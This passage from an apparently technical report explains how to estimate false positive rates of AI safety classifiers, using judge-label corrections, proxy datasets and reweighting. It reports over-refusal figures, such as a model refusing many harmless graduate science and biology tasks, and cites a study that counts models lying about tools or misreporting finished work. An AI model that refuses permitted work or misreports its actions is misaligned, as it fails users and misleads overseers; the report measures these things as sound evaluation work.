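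The raw figure was only two points off because the two kinds of error happened to nearly cancel out. If 10% of the flags were benign, the same labeller would label 27% of them benign, and the estimated FPR would be almost three times the true value.

The correction depends heavily on the labeller's error rates. If the labeller recognised 70% of harmful flags instead of 80%, the same 62% would imply a true share of 53%. The correction's denominator, Youden's J, determines how much errors are magnified. At J = 0.70, a one-point error in the raw share becomes 1.4 points in the corrected share, and at J = 0.20 it becomes five. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that J can vary greatly with the material. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 when grading one model's answers and 0.38 when grading another's. Error rates measured on last year's flags,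 or on another classifier's, may therefore be wrong for today's.

Sometimes the formula gives an impossible answer. If this labeller called 15% of flags benign, the corrected share would be −7%, which would mean that either the sample was unlucky or the assumed error rates don't apply to these flags.

The interval also has to account for uncertainty about the error rates. Edwards and colleagues describe a survey in which 5.3% of pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. Correcting for test errors lowers this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, largely because the estimate of how often the test clears people without HIV came from only 32 people. The corrected estimate is also imprecise when a developer measures a judge's error rate on only a few dozen harmful prompts.

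### Prediction-powered inference

A judge can label every flag, and people can label a few hundred. Prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combines the two without needing the judge's error rates. For the 8,000 flags, it works like this:

1. The judge labels all 8,000 flags and calls 62% of them benign.
2. People label a random 200 of the same flags and call 60% of them benign.
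3. The tester compares the two sets of labels on those 200. The judge called 62% of them benign, so it overstated the share by 2 points.
4. The tester subtracts this error from the judge's figure for all the flags, which gives 62% − 2 points, or 60%.

If the judge had called 65% of the full set benign, the estimate would have been 63%, because the 200 flags would then seem to include slightly too few benign ones.

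The margin of error is 1.96 × √(V₁/200 + V₂/8,000), where V₁ is the variance of the difference between the judge's label and the human one, and V₂ is the variance of the judge's labels. The second term is tiny because there are 8,000 judge labels. With human labels alone, the margin is 1.96 × √(V/200), where V is the variance of those labels. The method therefore narrows the interval when V₁ is clearly smaller than V, meaning that the judge's errors vary less than the human labels.

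When nearly all flags are benign, V is already small, and a mediocre judge makes the estimate less precise. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) adds a weight that reduces the judge's influence when it is uninformative. The table compares the methods for a judge that correctly labels 90% of benign flags and 80% of harmful ones. All rows use large-sample formulas and the same 200 human labels.

| Method | Margin if 60% of flags are benign | Margin if 95% are benign |
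|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.8 points | ±3.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±7.0 points | ±6.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.3 points | ±4.4 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.9 points | ±2.7 points |

PPI++ makes an estimate from the 200 human labels about as precise as one from 390 human labels alone when 60% of prompts are benign, and from 250 when 95% are. Rogan–Gladen does worse than human labels alone in both cases. Lee and colleagues found something similar when they tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better. After a Rogan–Gladen correction, none of the seven gave a more precise estimate than using the same human labels directly. By their formula, a judge equally accurate on both classes needs an accuracy above about 85% to improve on human labels alone, even in the most favourable case.

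Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. Lee and colleagues still prefer Rogan–Gladen, because it stays unbiased when the human-labelled set has a different share of benign items from the flags under study, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference does not. The choice therefore depends on where the human labels come from. A developer that can label a fresh random sample of its own flags should use prediction-powered inference, while one that has to reuse an old validation set is better off with Rogan–Gladen, as long as it has some reason to trust the old error rates. (Reweighting to a different traffic mix is a separate problem.)

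PPI++ can do worse than human labels alone because it estimates the weight from the same small human sample. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *No Free Lunch* that it does better only if the correlation between judge and human labels exceeds roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of human labels. The threshold is about 0.07 with 200 labels, which the judge in the table easily exceeds, and about 0.24 with 20. They also found that the standard version tends to give intervals that are too narrow. Splitting the human labels in half, estimating the weight on each half and applying it to the other avoids this. The labels used to correct the judge should not also be used to tune its instructions, because, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses, the method is valid only if the predictions are independent of the data under analysis.

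*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026) tested these methods on 568 conversations between users and AI agents that experts had already labeled safe or risky. Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as a judge, labeled 65.5% of them risky, and the experts 52.5%. An interval built from the judge's labels alone was less than half as wide as one built from 100 expert labels, but it almost never contained the correct rate. PPI++ corrected the bias and made the 100 expert labels as informative as about 143. The gain is modest, but it requires only some judge calls. Martinon and colleagues advise having at least 50 human labels before relying on the usual intervals.

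### Sampling by the classifier's score

Flags just above the classifier's threshold are usually more often benign than flags with very high scores, so a tester can get a more precise estimate from the same number of labels by sampling the two groups separately. Suppose 5,000 of the 8,000 flags are near the threshold and 84% of those are benign, while 20% of the 3,000 high-scoring flags are benign. Overall, 60% are benign, as before. If reviewers label 125 flags from the lower band and 75 from the upper one, in proportion to the bands' sizes, the margin falls from 6.8 points to 5.3, the same as with plain prediction-powered inference but without a judge.

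The best split, called Neyman allocation, gives each band labels in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels. Here that means 121 labels for the lower band, nearest the threshold, and 79 for the higher band. This is almost the same as the proportional split because the high-scoring flags are also quite mixed. Putting 150 labels in the lower band, where the decisions are hardest, and 50 in the higher band would be slightly worse than the proportional split. If only 1% of the high-scoring flags were benign, though, the lower band should get 172 of the 200 labels.

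If the labels aren't split between the bands in proportion to the bands' sizes, the tester has to weight each band's benign rate by its share of all flags. With 150 labels from the lower band and 50 from the upper, about 136 of the 200 labeled flags would be benign, or 68%. The correct estimate is 0.625 × 84% + 0.375 × 20%, or 60%.

Bands can also group prompts by the subject of the request or by the judge's confidence. When Martinon and colleagues split their conversations by type of application, the 100 expert labels were worth about 157, slightly more than when they concentrated labels on cases where the judge was unsure. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) groups items by the judge's confidence and estimates the judge's error rates separately in each group, restricting them to a plausible range. This cut the mean squared error by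 up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative tested, with the largest gains when human labels were few. The restriction can introduce some bias in exchange for less random variation.

Labeling requests that scored just below the threshold shows how many false positives a stricter setting would add. Suppose 20,000 of the 10 million requests scored slightly too low to be flagged, and reviewers find that 190 of a random 200 of these are benign. Lowering the threshold to flag all 20,000 would add about 19,000 false positives to the existing 4,800, raising the FPR from 0.048% to about 0.24%. A random sample of 200 from all unflagged requests would probably have included none of these 20,000.

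## Testing on substitute data

Testers who cannot see production traffic have to run the classifier on a proxy dataset, a set of prompts that stands in for the real ones. They mostly use four kinds, and the same classifier can have a very different false positive rate on each.

| Proxy dataset | Examples | What the share of blocked prompts estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Donated chat logs | WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M | The average rate for people who tried a free chatbot in 2023 or 2024 |
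| Harmless prompts that look dangerous | XSTest, OR-Bench | The rate on requests close to the classifier's boundary |
| Exam questions | GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam | The rate in particular academic subjects |
| Synthetic traffic | Prompts generated by a language model | The rate for whatever mix of requests the tester asked for |

Only donated logs come close to a representative sample of ordinary use, so they are the natural starting point for estimating an overall false positive rate. The other sets are better for finding which kinds of input a classifier gets wrong.

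### Donated chat logs

WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. They come from a public website that offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose users agreed to have their transcripts published with identifying details removed. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains another million, collected in 2023 by the team behind Chatbot Arena. Many of its users came to try out chatbots, so it probably has more trick questions than everyday use does. In both datasets, people wrote the prompts for their own reasons, and nobody selected the prompts for looking dangerous.

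Anthropic and OpenAI have both compared WildChat with their own traffic. Anthropic's comparison is more direct because it concerns safety classifiers. In it, Cunningham and colleagues set two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The older system, which checks requests and replies separately, refused 0.073% of production traffic, and the newer one, which uses a single exchange classifier, refused 0.038%. WildChat therefore overstated the production rate by a factor of 1.4 for the older system and 2.6 for the newer one.

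The WildChat rates are fairly close to the production rates for a free public dataset. But the two systems had the same rate on WildChat and differed almost twofold in production, so we can't use WildChat rates to predict which of two classifiers will block less. Part of the production difference may come from the traffic, since the two systems guarded different models in the paper's attack tests.

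Classifiers that flag the same share of a dataset can also differ widely on particular subjects. Cunningham and colleagues set a linear probe and two larger classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and found that the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the other two did. Suppose 2% of a chat log is about science. One classifier flags 1% of the science and 0.08% of everything else, and another flags 4% of the science and 0.02% of everything else. Both flag about 0.1% of the log. On a service where science makes up 20% of use, the first would flag 0.26% of requests and the second 0.82%.

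Anthropic's figures are flag rates, not FPRs, so WildChat could instead have understated the production FPR. If half of the WildChat flags were correct but only a tenth of the production flags were, the older system's FPR would be 0.05% on WildChat and 0.066% in production. A tester can count the false positives on WildChat by labelling the flagged conversations, which number only about 100 in every 100,000 at this threshold.

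The paper's two-stage cascade refused 0.036% of production traffic, but this doesn't give a third comparison because the cascade's rate on WildChat is known only to be below 0.1%. The developers set the second stage to flag 0.1% of WildChat on its own, but they set the first stage to catch the vast majority of the attacks in their internal test data. The cascade refuses an exchange only if both stages flag it. If the first stage cleared 40% of what the second would have flagged, the cascade would refuse 0.06% of WildChat, and the drop to 0.036% in production would be much smaller than the exchange classifier's.

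OpenAI's comparison is larger but measures something else. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, examined how often models misbehave, not how often a classifier blocks a request. They worked as follows:

1. They drew about 100,000 conversations from WildChat at random.
2. They had each of five recent OpenAI models write a new final reply to every conversation.
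3. A judge model checked the replies for 19 kinds of bad behaviour, such as fabricating facts or producing hateful content.
4. They compared each rate with the rate in the same model's production traffic, which they estimated from at least 200,000 or so conversations per model.

For three of the models, the rates predicted from WildChat differed from the production rates by roughly a factor of three on average. Across all the misalignment categories, the average was a factor of 3.6. 95% of the predictions fell within a factor of 11 of the production rate. Predictions this rough are still useful for behaviours whose rates span four orders of magnitude. Replaying a developer's own past traffic gave smaller errors, but outsiders can't do that.

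If the same errors applied to a classifier, a WildChat FPR of 0.05% would typically mean a production FPR between 0.017% and 0.15%, though it could plausibly be as low as 0.005% or as high as 0.55%. Sampling error is small by comparison. At a rate of 0.05%, 100,000 benign conversations produce about 50 flags, which gives a margin of error of 28%. Testing a million conversations would cut that margin to 9%, but it would not reduce the error caused by differences between WildChat users and production users.

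False positive rates measured on substitute data may transfer to production less well than misbehaviour rates do. A model can fabricate a fact in a conversation about almost anything, but a chemical weapons classifier draws most of its false positives from the small share of conversations that touch on chemistry. If production traffic has three times as much chemistry as WildChat, the classifier's FPR will be nearly three times as high in production. For Anthropic's two systems, the rates differed by less than a factor of three, but both systems came from one developer and had the same narrow purpose.

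Sheahan and Carroll picked out six behaviours that mostly concern AI agents, such as lying about tools or misreporting finished work. WildChat's errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. The errors may be even larger for a coding product, because the production data came from ChatGPT, where agents do less of the work than in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. About two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had two user messages or fewer, and 3% contained only a greeting. Such conversations provide almost no evidence of how often a cybersecurity classifier interrupts a programmer's agent on the hundredth step of a task.

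### Harmless prompts that look dangerous

Over-refusal benchmarks collect harmless prompts that a crude filter would block. XSTest, from 2023, has 250 of these prompts, in ten types. One prompt asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. OR-Bench has about 80,000 prompts generated with a language model, including a harder subset of about 1,000 that even leading models tend to refuse.

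These sets are efficient because they produce many errors. If a classifier flags 30% of such prompts, a tester can measure that rate to within about six percentage points using 250 of them. Measuring an FPR of 0.05% with similar relative precision takes about 192,000 ordinary prompts. A developer can therefore run a benchmark like XSTest on every new version of a classifier and quickly see whether it has started to flag harmless prompts, such as questions about how to kill a computer process.

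The result says little about how often users get blocked, because the benchmark doesn't show how often people send such prompts. If borderline requests make up a share b of benign traffic, then

FPR = b × (rate on borderline requests) + (1 − b) × (rate on ordinary requests)

Suppose the classifier flags 30% of borderline but harmless requests and 0.01% of ordinary ones. Its false positive rate is about 0.04% if borderline requests make up 0.1% of harmless traffic, and about 1.5% if they make up 5%. The benchmark score would be the same in both cases.

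The borderline rate also depends on who wrote the prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put several safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and counted the benign prompts that went unanswered. One set had 100 benign prompts written as counterparts to the harmful prompts in a safety benchmark, and the other had 400 sampled from OR-Bench.

| Safeguard | Matched benign prompts | OR-Bench sample |
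|---|---|---|
| Instruction that encourages the model to refuse | 39% | 86% |
| Guard model (a separate classifier) | 26% | 35% |
| Linear probe on a middle layer | 26% | 25% |
| None | 8% | 16% |

The instruction in the top row is not a classifier, but it shows how much false positive rates can differ between two "benign" sets. It stops four in ten of the harmless requests in the matched prompts and nearly nine in ten of those in OR-Bench. Neither figure measures how often it would stop an ordinary request, such as one for a recipe.

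When Alotaibi and Ahmed counted only the probe's own blocks, it stopped 26% of the matched prompts and 15% of the OR-Bench sample, so OR-Bench isn't simply the harder of the two. The rest of the 25% refusal rate on OR-Bench came from the model refusing by itself. Such refusals can obscure the classifier's own false positives. Llama-2-7b-chat, a more cautious model, refused 50% of the matched prompts and 88% of the OR-Bench sample with no safeguard added. To measure the classifier's FPR, a tester should count its verdicts, or the notices it triggers, instead of searching the replies for apologies.

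Alotaibi and Ahmed also show that a threshold set on ordinary prompts may not hold elsewhere. When they set the middle-layer probe to block 1% of 805 general instructions, it blocked 26% of the matched benign prompts. The probes may react partly to the kind of text and not only to harm. In pairwise comparisons, a second probe on an early layer scored prompts from one harmless collection higher than prompts from another about 87% of the time, but it scored harmful prompts higher than benign ones only 64% of the time. A classifier like this has no stable FPR, because its results depend heavily on the style and subject of the harmless text it receives.

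Testing each safeguard separately also underestimated failures. Of the matched prompts, 60% failed against at least one of the seven safeguards when each ran alone, but 83% failed when all seven ran together. Some of the safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, which affects what the others process. Testers should therefore run the whole system that users encounter, although the gap between separate and combined results would probably be smaller in a production system with fewer and better parts.

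### Exam questions and the tests of Fable 5

Exam questions have clear subjects and mostly harmless purposes, and many organisations already run them on every new model. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, these organisations measured its safeguards almost by accident.

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused many biology and cybersecurity questions, so Vals AI let Opus 4.8 answer the ones Fable 5 refused. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports a GPQA Diamond score of 93.18% with these substitute answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that the score fell to 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures.

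These two scores show roughly how many questions the safeguards blocked. Fable 5 correctly answered 55.56% of the questions itself. Opus 4.8 correctly answered another 37.62%, all of which Fable 5 must have refused. The remaining 6.82% got a wrong answer from one model or the other. Fable 5 therefore refused between 37.6% and 44.4% of the questions.

The share of GPQA Diamond questions blocked is close to an FPR for graduate science questions, because answering an exam question rarely helps anyone build a weapon. Most of the blocks were probably deliberate, since the broad block Anthropic applied at launch covered both chemistry and biology, which together make up more than half of GPQA Diamond.

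Artificial Analysis (2026), another testing company, evaluated Fable 5 before its release with Anthropic's support. It recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 on 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Biology, medicine and chemistry make up less than a fifth of that exam, so the lower rate doesn't mean that the safeguards flagged a much smaller share of its science questions. In September, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gave counts for the next version on two sets of computing tasks. The table lists these results with others from the same period.

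| Test | Model | Share refused or switched | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (office work) | Fable 5 | 2% | Artificial Analysis |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Fable 5 | 9% | Artificial Analysis |
| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | Fable 5 | 9% | Artificial Analysis |
| Agents' Last Exam (long tasks for agents) | Fable 5 | About 35% | *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* |
| GPQA Diamond | Fable 5 | 38% to 44% | Calculated from Vals AI's scores |
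| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | Fable 5.1 | 9% (23 of 267) | Vals AI |
| SRE Bench (keeping online services running) | Fable 5.1 | 74% (195 of 262) | Vals AI |

The table is consistent with Anthropic's launch figure of under 5% of sessions. If Fable 5 blocked 90% of sessions about biology or chemistry and 1% of all others, the overall share would stay below 5% as long as those subjects made up less than about 4.5% of sessions. Half the questions on an exam can easily be about those subjects, but most people use the model to write code or emails. The 2% on office work is probably closer to what a typical customer saw.

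False positive rates measured on substitute data are most informative when the tester reports them by category of prompt, because readers can then find the category that resembles their own traffic. An average over the whole test set mostly reflects how many prompts it contains from each category.

#### Counting blocks instead of lost points

A drop in a benchmark score is a poor measure of how many tasks were blocked. On SRE Bench, the safeguards sent 74% of Fable 5.1's tasks to a weaker model, but counting those tasks as failures lowered the score by only 12 points, from 22.90% to 10.69%. The tasks were so hard that the weaker model failed most of them anyway. On the overall Vals Index, counting Fable 5's refusals as failures lowered the score from 75.14% to 74.92%. This suggests that few of the index's tasks were affected but, for the same reason, doesn't show how few.

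Testers can also miss blocks. In Claude Code, the answer text did not show the switch to Opus 4.8. The tool recorded the switch in a separate log event, which evaluators had to find before they could tell which model wrote the answer they were grading.

Reported rates also use different units. For Fable 5, Artificial Analysis reported switches to weaker models on about 8% of tasks across its whole index. For Fable 5.1, it reported that the weaker models produced about 4% of the output tokens. These figures don't show that blocking halved, because one long answer can contain more tokens than dozens of short ones.

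#### The same tasks in different software

LatchBio, a company that makes data-analysis software for biologists, ran Fable 5.1 through 10,552 attempts at biology tasks. It used two harnesses, the programs that pass the task to the model and carry out its commands. On one set of tasks, SpatialBench-Verified, the model refused 49.3% of the time in Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. For the older Opus 5, the pattern was mostly reversed. The refusal rate can therefore change about threefold with the harness even when the prompts stay the same, so testers should use the software that customers use.

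Outside its biosecurity tests, LatchBio found that most refusals came after the model had started work. In the median case, the model had written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. In 40% of these cases it had opened a file in a format biologists use for gene-activity data, and LatchBio suspects that the raw data triggered the block. This fits Anthropic's explanation that its checks cover files, memory and search results as well as the typed message. A test set of single questions, like XSTest or most of WildChat, would miss such blocks.

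Not all of these refusals are false positives. LatchBio's tasks included pathogen biology, such as how viruses escape the immune system, and Anthropic's policy is to block much of that work. Others look more like mistakes, or at least a very wide safety margin. The model often refused to interpret how human genetic variants affect a patient's response to drugs, yet it never refused questions about zebrafish or mice. Before calculating an FPR, the tester has to label the tasks under the developer's policy, because the people who wrote the benchmark may define "benign" quite differently.

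Results like these also go out of date quickly. The GPQA figure from June predates Anthropic's August update to the biology classifier, so it would be wrong to quote it as Fable 5's current rate. The update kept the blocks on research topics such as virology, which is probably why LatchBio still ran into so many in September.

### Synthetic traffic

A tester can also ask a language model to write the prompts, which takes little effort and can cover uses missing from public logs. For example, a tester could generate a company's code repository, a bug report and a 60-step repair, then see where the classifier interrupts. The tester can also change one thing at a time, such as by sending the same request to summarise a folder with and without a paper on influenza in it. If only the version with the paper is blocked, the paper is the cause.

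The overall rate from synthetic traffic is much less useful, because the tester chooses the mix of topics. Generating ten times as many biology prompts can raise the measured FPR several-fold even if the classifier is unchanged. Generated prompts are probably also tidier than real ones, with fewer typos, half-finished thoughts and pasted error messages. Nobody knows in advance whether this makes a given classifier more or less likely to flag them.

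Sheahan and Carroll had a judge model look for any misbehaviour in models' replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. They compared the resulting ranking with published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial test conversations. For the 11 models that appeared in both, the rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. This supports using synthetic data to rank models, but not to estimate how often they misbehave, because a synthetic test could overestimate every model's rate tenfold and still rank them perfectly. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that both methods may only be picking up general quality. For classifiers, synthetic traffic is therefore better suited to comparing versions than to estimating an FPR.

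Tests on synthetic prompts can underestimate the false positive rate if the developer also trained the classifier on synthetic data, as Anthropic did with the systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. If the test prompts come from the same generator with similar instructions, they resemble the training examples more than real requests do, and the classifier will probably make fewer mistakes on them. Using a different model and different instructions for the test set reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

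### Contaminated and outdated sets

Public test sets become less informative once developers use them. For example, Anthropic chose its thresholds so that each system would refuse 0.1% of WildChat. An outsider who tested either system on WildChat would therefore find a rate of about 0.1%, however good or bad the classifier was. To learn anything new, the outsider would need to use different prompts or break the WildChat result down by subject.

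Training on a public set does similar damage. A developer might include WildChat conversations among its examples of harmless traffic, or teach the classifier to let all 250 XSTest prompts through. The false positive rate on those prompts then falls, but it may hardly change on similar prompts from real users. With an over-refusal benchmark, a tester can check for this fairly easily by writing 200 new prompts of the same types and comparing the results. If the classifier flags 2% of the published prompts and 30% of the new ones, it has flagged 60 new prompts instead of the four expected at a 2% rate, and that gap is far too large to be chance.

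Keeping the test set private prevents this, but an outside tester has to send the prompts to the developer's servers to run them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains a well-known set of reasoning puzzles, declined to run its private test on Fable 5 because Anthropic required 30 days' data retention. A tester without a zero-retention agreement can write a new batch of prompts for each round and treat the old ones as public.

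The age of substitute data seems to matter less for ordinary chat than one might expect. Predictions from WildChat were accurate to within a small factor for recent OpenAI models, even though the conversations were two to three years old. People still ask chatbots for help with essays and recipes. The large errors came from agents, which hardly existed when WildChat was collected.

An old log also can't show how users would react to the new classifier. People who get blocked often rephrase their requests, give up or move to another product. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the safeguards. If security engineers leave, the FPR in production will be lower than an estimate from the old log. A more capable model may also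 attract specialists who had no use for GPT-3.5, which would raise the rate, and a chat log from 2023 can't show which effect is larger.

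## Correcting for differences between test data and real use

A tester who has measured a false positive rate on a proxy dataset can often correct it for known differences between the proxy and production traffic. The tester weights some test prompts more heavily than others so that the mix of prompts matches real use. This requires information about the mix of real requests, but no labels for them. It can't correct for kinds of requests that are missing from the proxy.

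### Which changes move the rate

In label shift, the share of harmful requests changes, but benign and harmful requests each look the same as before. As shown earlier, this changes precision but not the FPR.

In covariate shift, the mix of requests changes, but the correct label for each request stays the same. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) gives the example of two hospitals whose patients differ in age and background, but where the same symptoms indicate the same disease. If a chatbot gains many biology students, its benign requests change and the classifier's FPR probably rises.

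A classifier's false positive rate can be much higher in real use than on test data. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set several attack detectors to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then ran them on benign prompts from real chatbot users. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the ToxicChat prompts, depending on which language model it guarded. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model flagged more than 5% of the prompts.

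Chance explains little of this. The thresholds came from only 200 Dolly prompts, but sampling error from a set that size would rarely push the rate above about 9%. Some of MTK's excess may come from its design, since it compares new prompts with stored examples that include Dolly prompts. But detectors that don't use Dolly also exceeded 5% in most cases.

When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's thresholds on ToxicChat, MTK flagged 3.2% to 5.4% of other ToxicChat prompts. Thresholds also carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either. This supports starting with donated chat logs and then correcting for the remaining differences.

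### Reweighting by subject

The simplest correction divides the benign test prompts into strata, measures the FPR in each, and averages the rates using each stratum's share of real benign traffic:

FPR = Σ (share of real benign traffic × FPR in the stratum)

Here is an invented example with three strata:

| Stratum | FPR in the stratum | Share of proxy | Share of real traffic | Weight per prompt |
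|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.02% | 60% | 30% | 0.50 |
| Coding | 0.1% | 35% | 68% | 1.94 |
| Biology | 8% | 5% | 2% | 0.40 |
| Overall FPR | | 0.447% | 0.234% | |

The uncorrected rate is nearly twice the corrected one, mostly because the proxy contains too many biology prompts. The weights in the last column are the real share divided by the proxy share. Averaging over all prompts with these weights, a method called importance weighting, gives the same 0.234%.

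The corrected rate still has sampling error. If the proxy has 10,000 benign prompts, the 95% margin is about 0.086 percentage points. Most of that comes from coding, which has only three or four flags in 3,500 test prompts but makes up two thirds of real traffic. A tester who can choose the prompts can reduce the margin to 0.061 points with the same total by including more coding prompts, using about 1,400 chat, 6,900 coding and 1,700 biology prompts.

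Reweighting assumes that the proxy's prompts within each stratum resemble those of real users. Suppose the proxy's biology prompts are exam questions, and the classifier flags only 2% of the biology questions that real users ask. The true FPR is then 0.114%, half the corrected estimate, even though every stratum's share is correct.

Narrower strata reduce this problem, because rates can vary widely within a subject. *Poly-Guard* (2025) divides one set of legal prompts into 18 risk categories. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail had an average FPR of 9.2% on the set, but 40% in one category and zero in seven others. But narrower strata contain fewer prompts, so the tester should split a subject only where the block rates seem to differ a lot.

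### Finding the real shares

An outsider can get approximate shares from the companies' usage reports. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) gives the share of ChatGPT messages on each topic up to September 2026. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* (2026) provides the data under a licence that allows anyone to reuse it with attribution. For Claude, The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that coding was the largest use in February 2026, at 35%.

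These figures may not match the traffic that a particular classifier screens. OpenAI's data leaves out business accounts and Codex, so it probably understates technical use. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that Opus models served 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of conversations in the chat app and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. If a classifier screens only the most capable model's traffic, the share of code in that traffic may therefore be much higher than the company-wide average suggests.

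The units also differ. OpenAI counts messages, while Anthropic mostly counts conversations, which can vary widely in length. The median conversation for writing a blog post has 13 rounds in the chat app or Cowork, but the median Claude Code session for the same purpose has a single human prompt. A tester who wants an FPR per request has to convert shares of conversations into shares of requests.

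Surveys are another source of data on how people use a model, but they count people rather than sessions. In Anthropic's survey, managers made up 23% of respondents, while management tasks made up 4% of sessions. Anthropic attributes the gap to managers using Claude for other kinds of work. Applying the block rate for management tasks to 23% of traffic would therefore give that rate almost six times too much weight.

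The effect of an error in the traffic shares depends on which strata it involves. In the three-stratum example, moving one percentage point of traffic from chat to coding raises the FPR by 0.0008 percentage points. Moving the same amount from chat to biology raises it by 0.08 percentage points, from 0.234% to 0.314%. If the tester knows only that biology makes up between 1% and 4% of traffic, the FPR could be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.39%.

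The most heavily blocked subjects often make up a small share of traffic, and small shares are easy to mismeasure. OpenAI's *Data dictionary* explains that automated classifiers assigned the topics and that researchers did not view the raw messages. Suppose a topic classifier recognises 90% of biology messages and mistakes 1% of other messages for biology. It would report a biology share of 2.8% when the true share is 2%, raising the estimated FPR to about 0.30%. If the company publishes the topic classifier's error rates, the tester can remove this bias with the Rogan–Gladen correction.

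Published topic categories may also be too broad to use. A report might have a category for health but none for virology, which could have a much higher block rate. The tester then has to guess what share of health traffic is about virology, and should show how the FPR changes under different guesses.

### Weighting individual prompts

A developer with unlabelled real prompts can calculate a weight for each test prompt without choosing strata. Białek, Kuberski and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, describe the usual procedure, which uses a second classifier that has nothing to do with safety:

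1. Mix the test prompts with a sample of real prompts, keeping a record of where each came from.
2. Train a source classifier to estimate the probability that a prompt came from real traffic.
3. For each test prompt, divide that probability by the probability that it came from the test set.
4. Multiply the result by the number of test prompts divided by the number of real prompts.

The result is called a density ratio. It estimates how much more common such a prompt is in real traffic than in the test set. With equal numbers of test and real prompts, a test prompt that looks 80% likely to be real gets a weight of 4, and one that looks 20% likely gets 0.25. The corrected FPR is then

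FPR = (total weight of flagged benign prompts) / (total weight of all benign prompts)

Nobody has to read the real prompts for this, but an automated system has to process them, which some customers' contracts may forbid.

#### Effective sample size

Large weights make the estimate unreliable. A common check is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each prompt. With equal weights, this is the number of prompts. With the weights in the three-stratum example, 10,000 prompts have an effective sample size of about 6,800, a modest loss.

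A few prompts with very large weights can make the estimate useless for measuring an FPR below 1%. Suppose 9,990 of the 10,000 prompts have a weight of 0.5 and the other ten have a weight of 500. Those ten prompts have half the total weight, and the effective sample size is only 40. If the safety classifier flags one of the ten, the estimated FPR rises by five percentage points. If it flags none of them, the estimate might be close to zero.

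Extreme weights are likely when the source classifier can easily tell the two sets apart. At equal sample sizes, a predicted probability of 99% gives a weight of 99, while 99.5% gives 199, so an error of half a percentage point roughly doubles the weight. *Locally Optimized Random Forests* (2019) calculates that the variance of the weights grows with the fourth power of 1 / (1 − probability), so raising the probability from 90% to 99% multiplies the variance by about 10,000.

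Prompt datasets are very easy to tell apart. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained a classifier on a language model's internal features to recognise which of 18 datasets a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Some of the features it could use reflected format, such as the layout of an email. A source classifier that relied on these would give extreme weights to prompts for reasons that may be unrelated to whether the safety classifier flags them.

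*Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) argues that the method is nearly impossible when the two sets barely overlap, unless the training data is extremely large. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) adds that samples of unequal size can cause severe bias. A developer with 10,000 labelled test prompts and 10 million real ones should therefore probably use only a sample of the real prompts.

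One remedy is to give the source classifier only a few features that could plausibly affect blocking, such as subject, language, length, and whether the request includes code or files. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a similar approach that estimates weights from slices of the data relevant to the model's errors. This is close to reweighting by stratum, which is often better for a developer who already knows which subjects account for most of the blocks.

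Another remedy is clipping, which caps the weights. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) justifies it mathematically, based on how the largest weights drive the variance. In the example with ten heavy prompts, capping the weights at 50 raises the effective sample size from 40 to about 1,100. But the ten prompts then have 9% of the total weight instead of 50%. If they represent a heavily blocked half of real traffic, the clipped estimate will be much too low. A tester who clips should report the estimate with several caps, because a result that changes greatly with the cap isn't reliable.

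#### When only some prompts have labels

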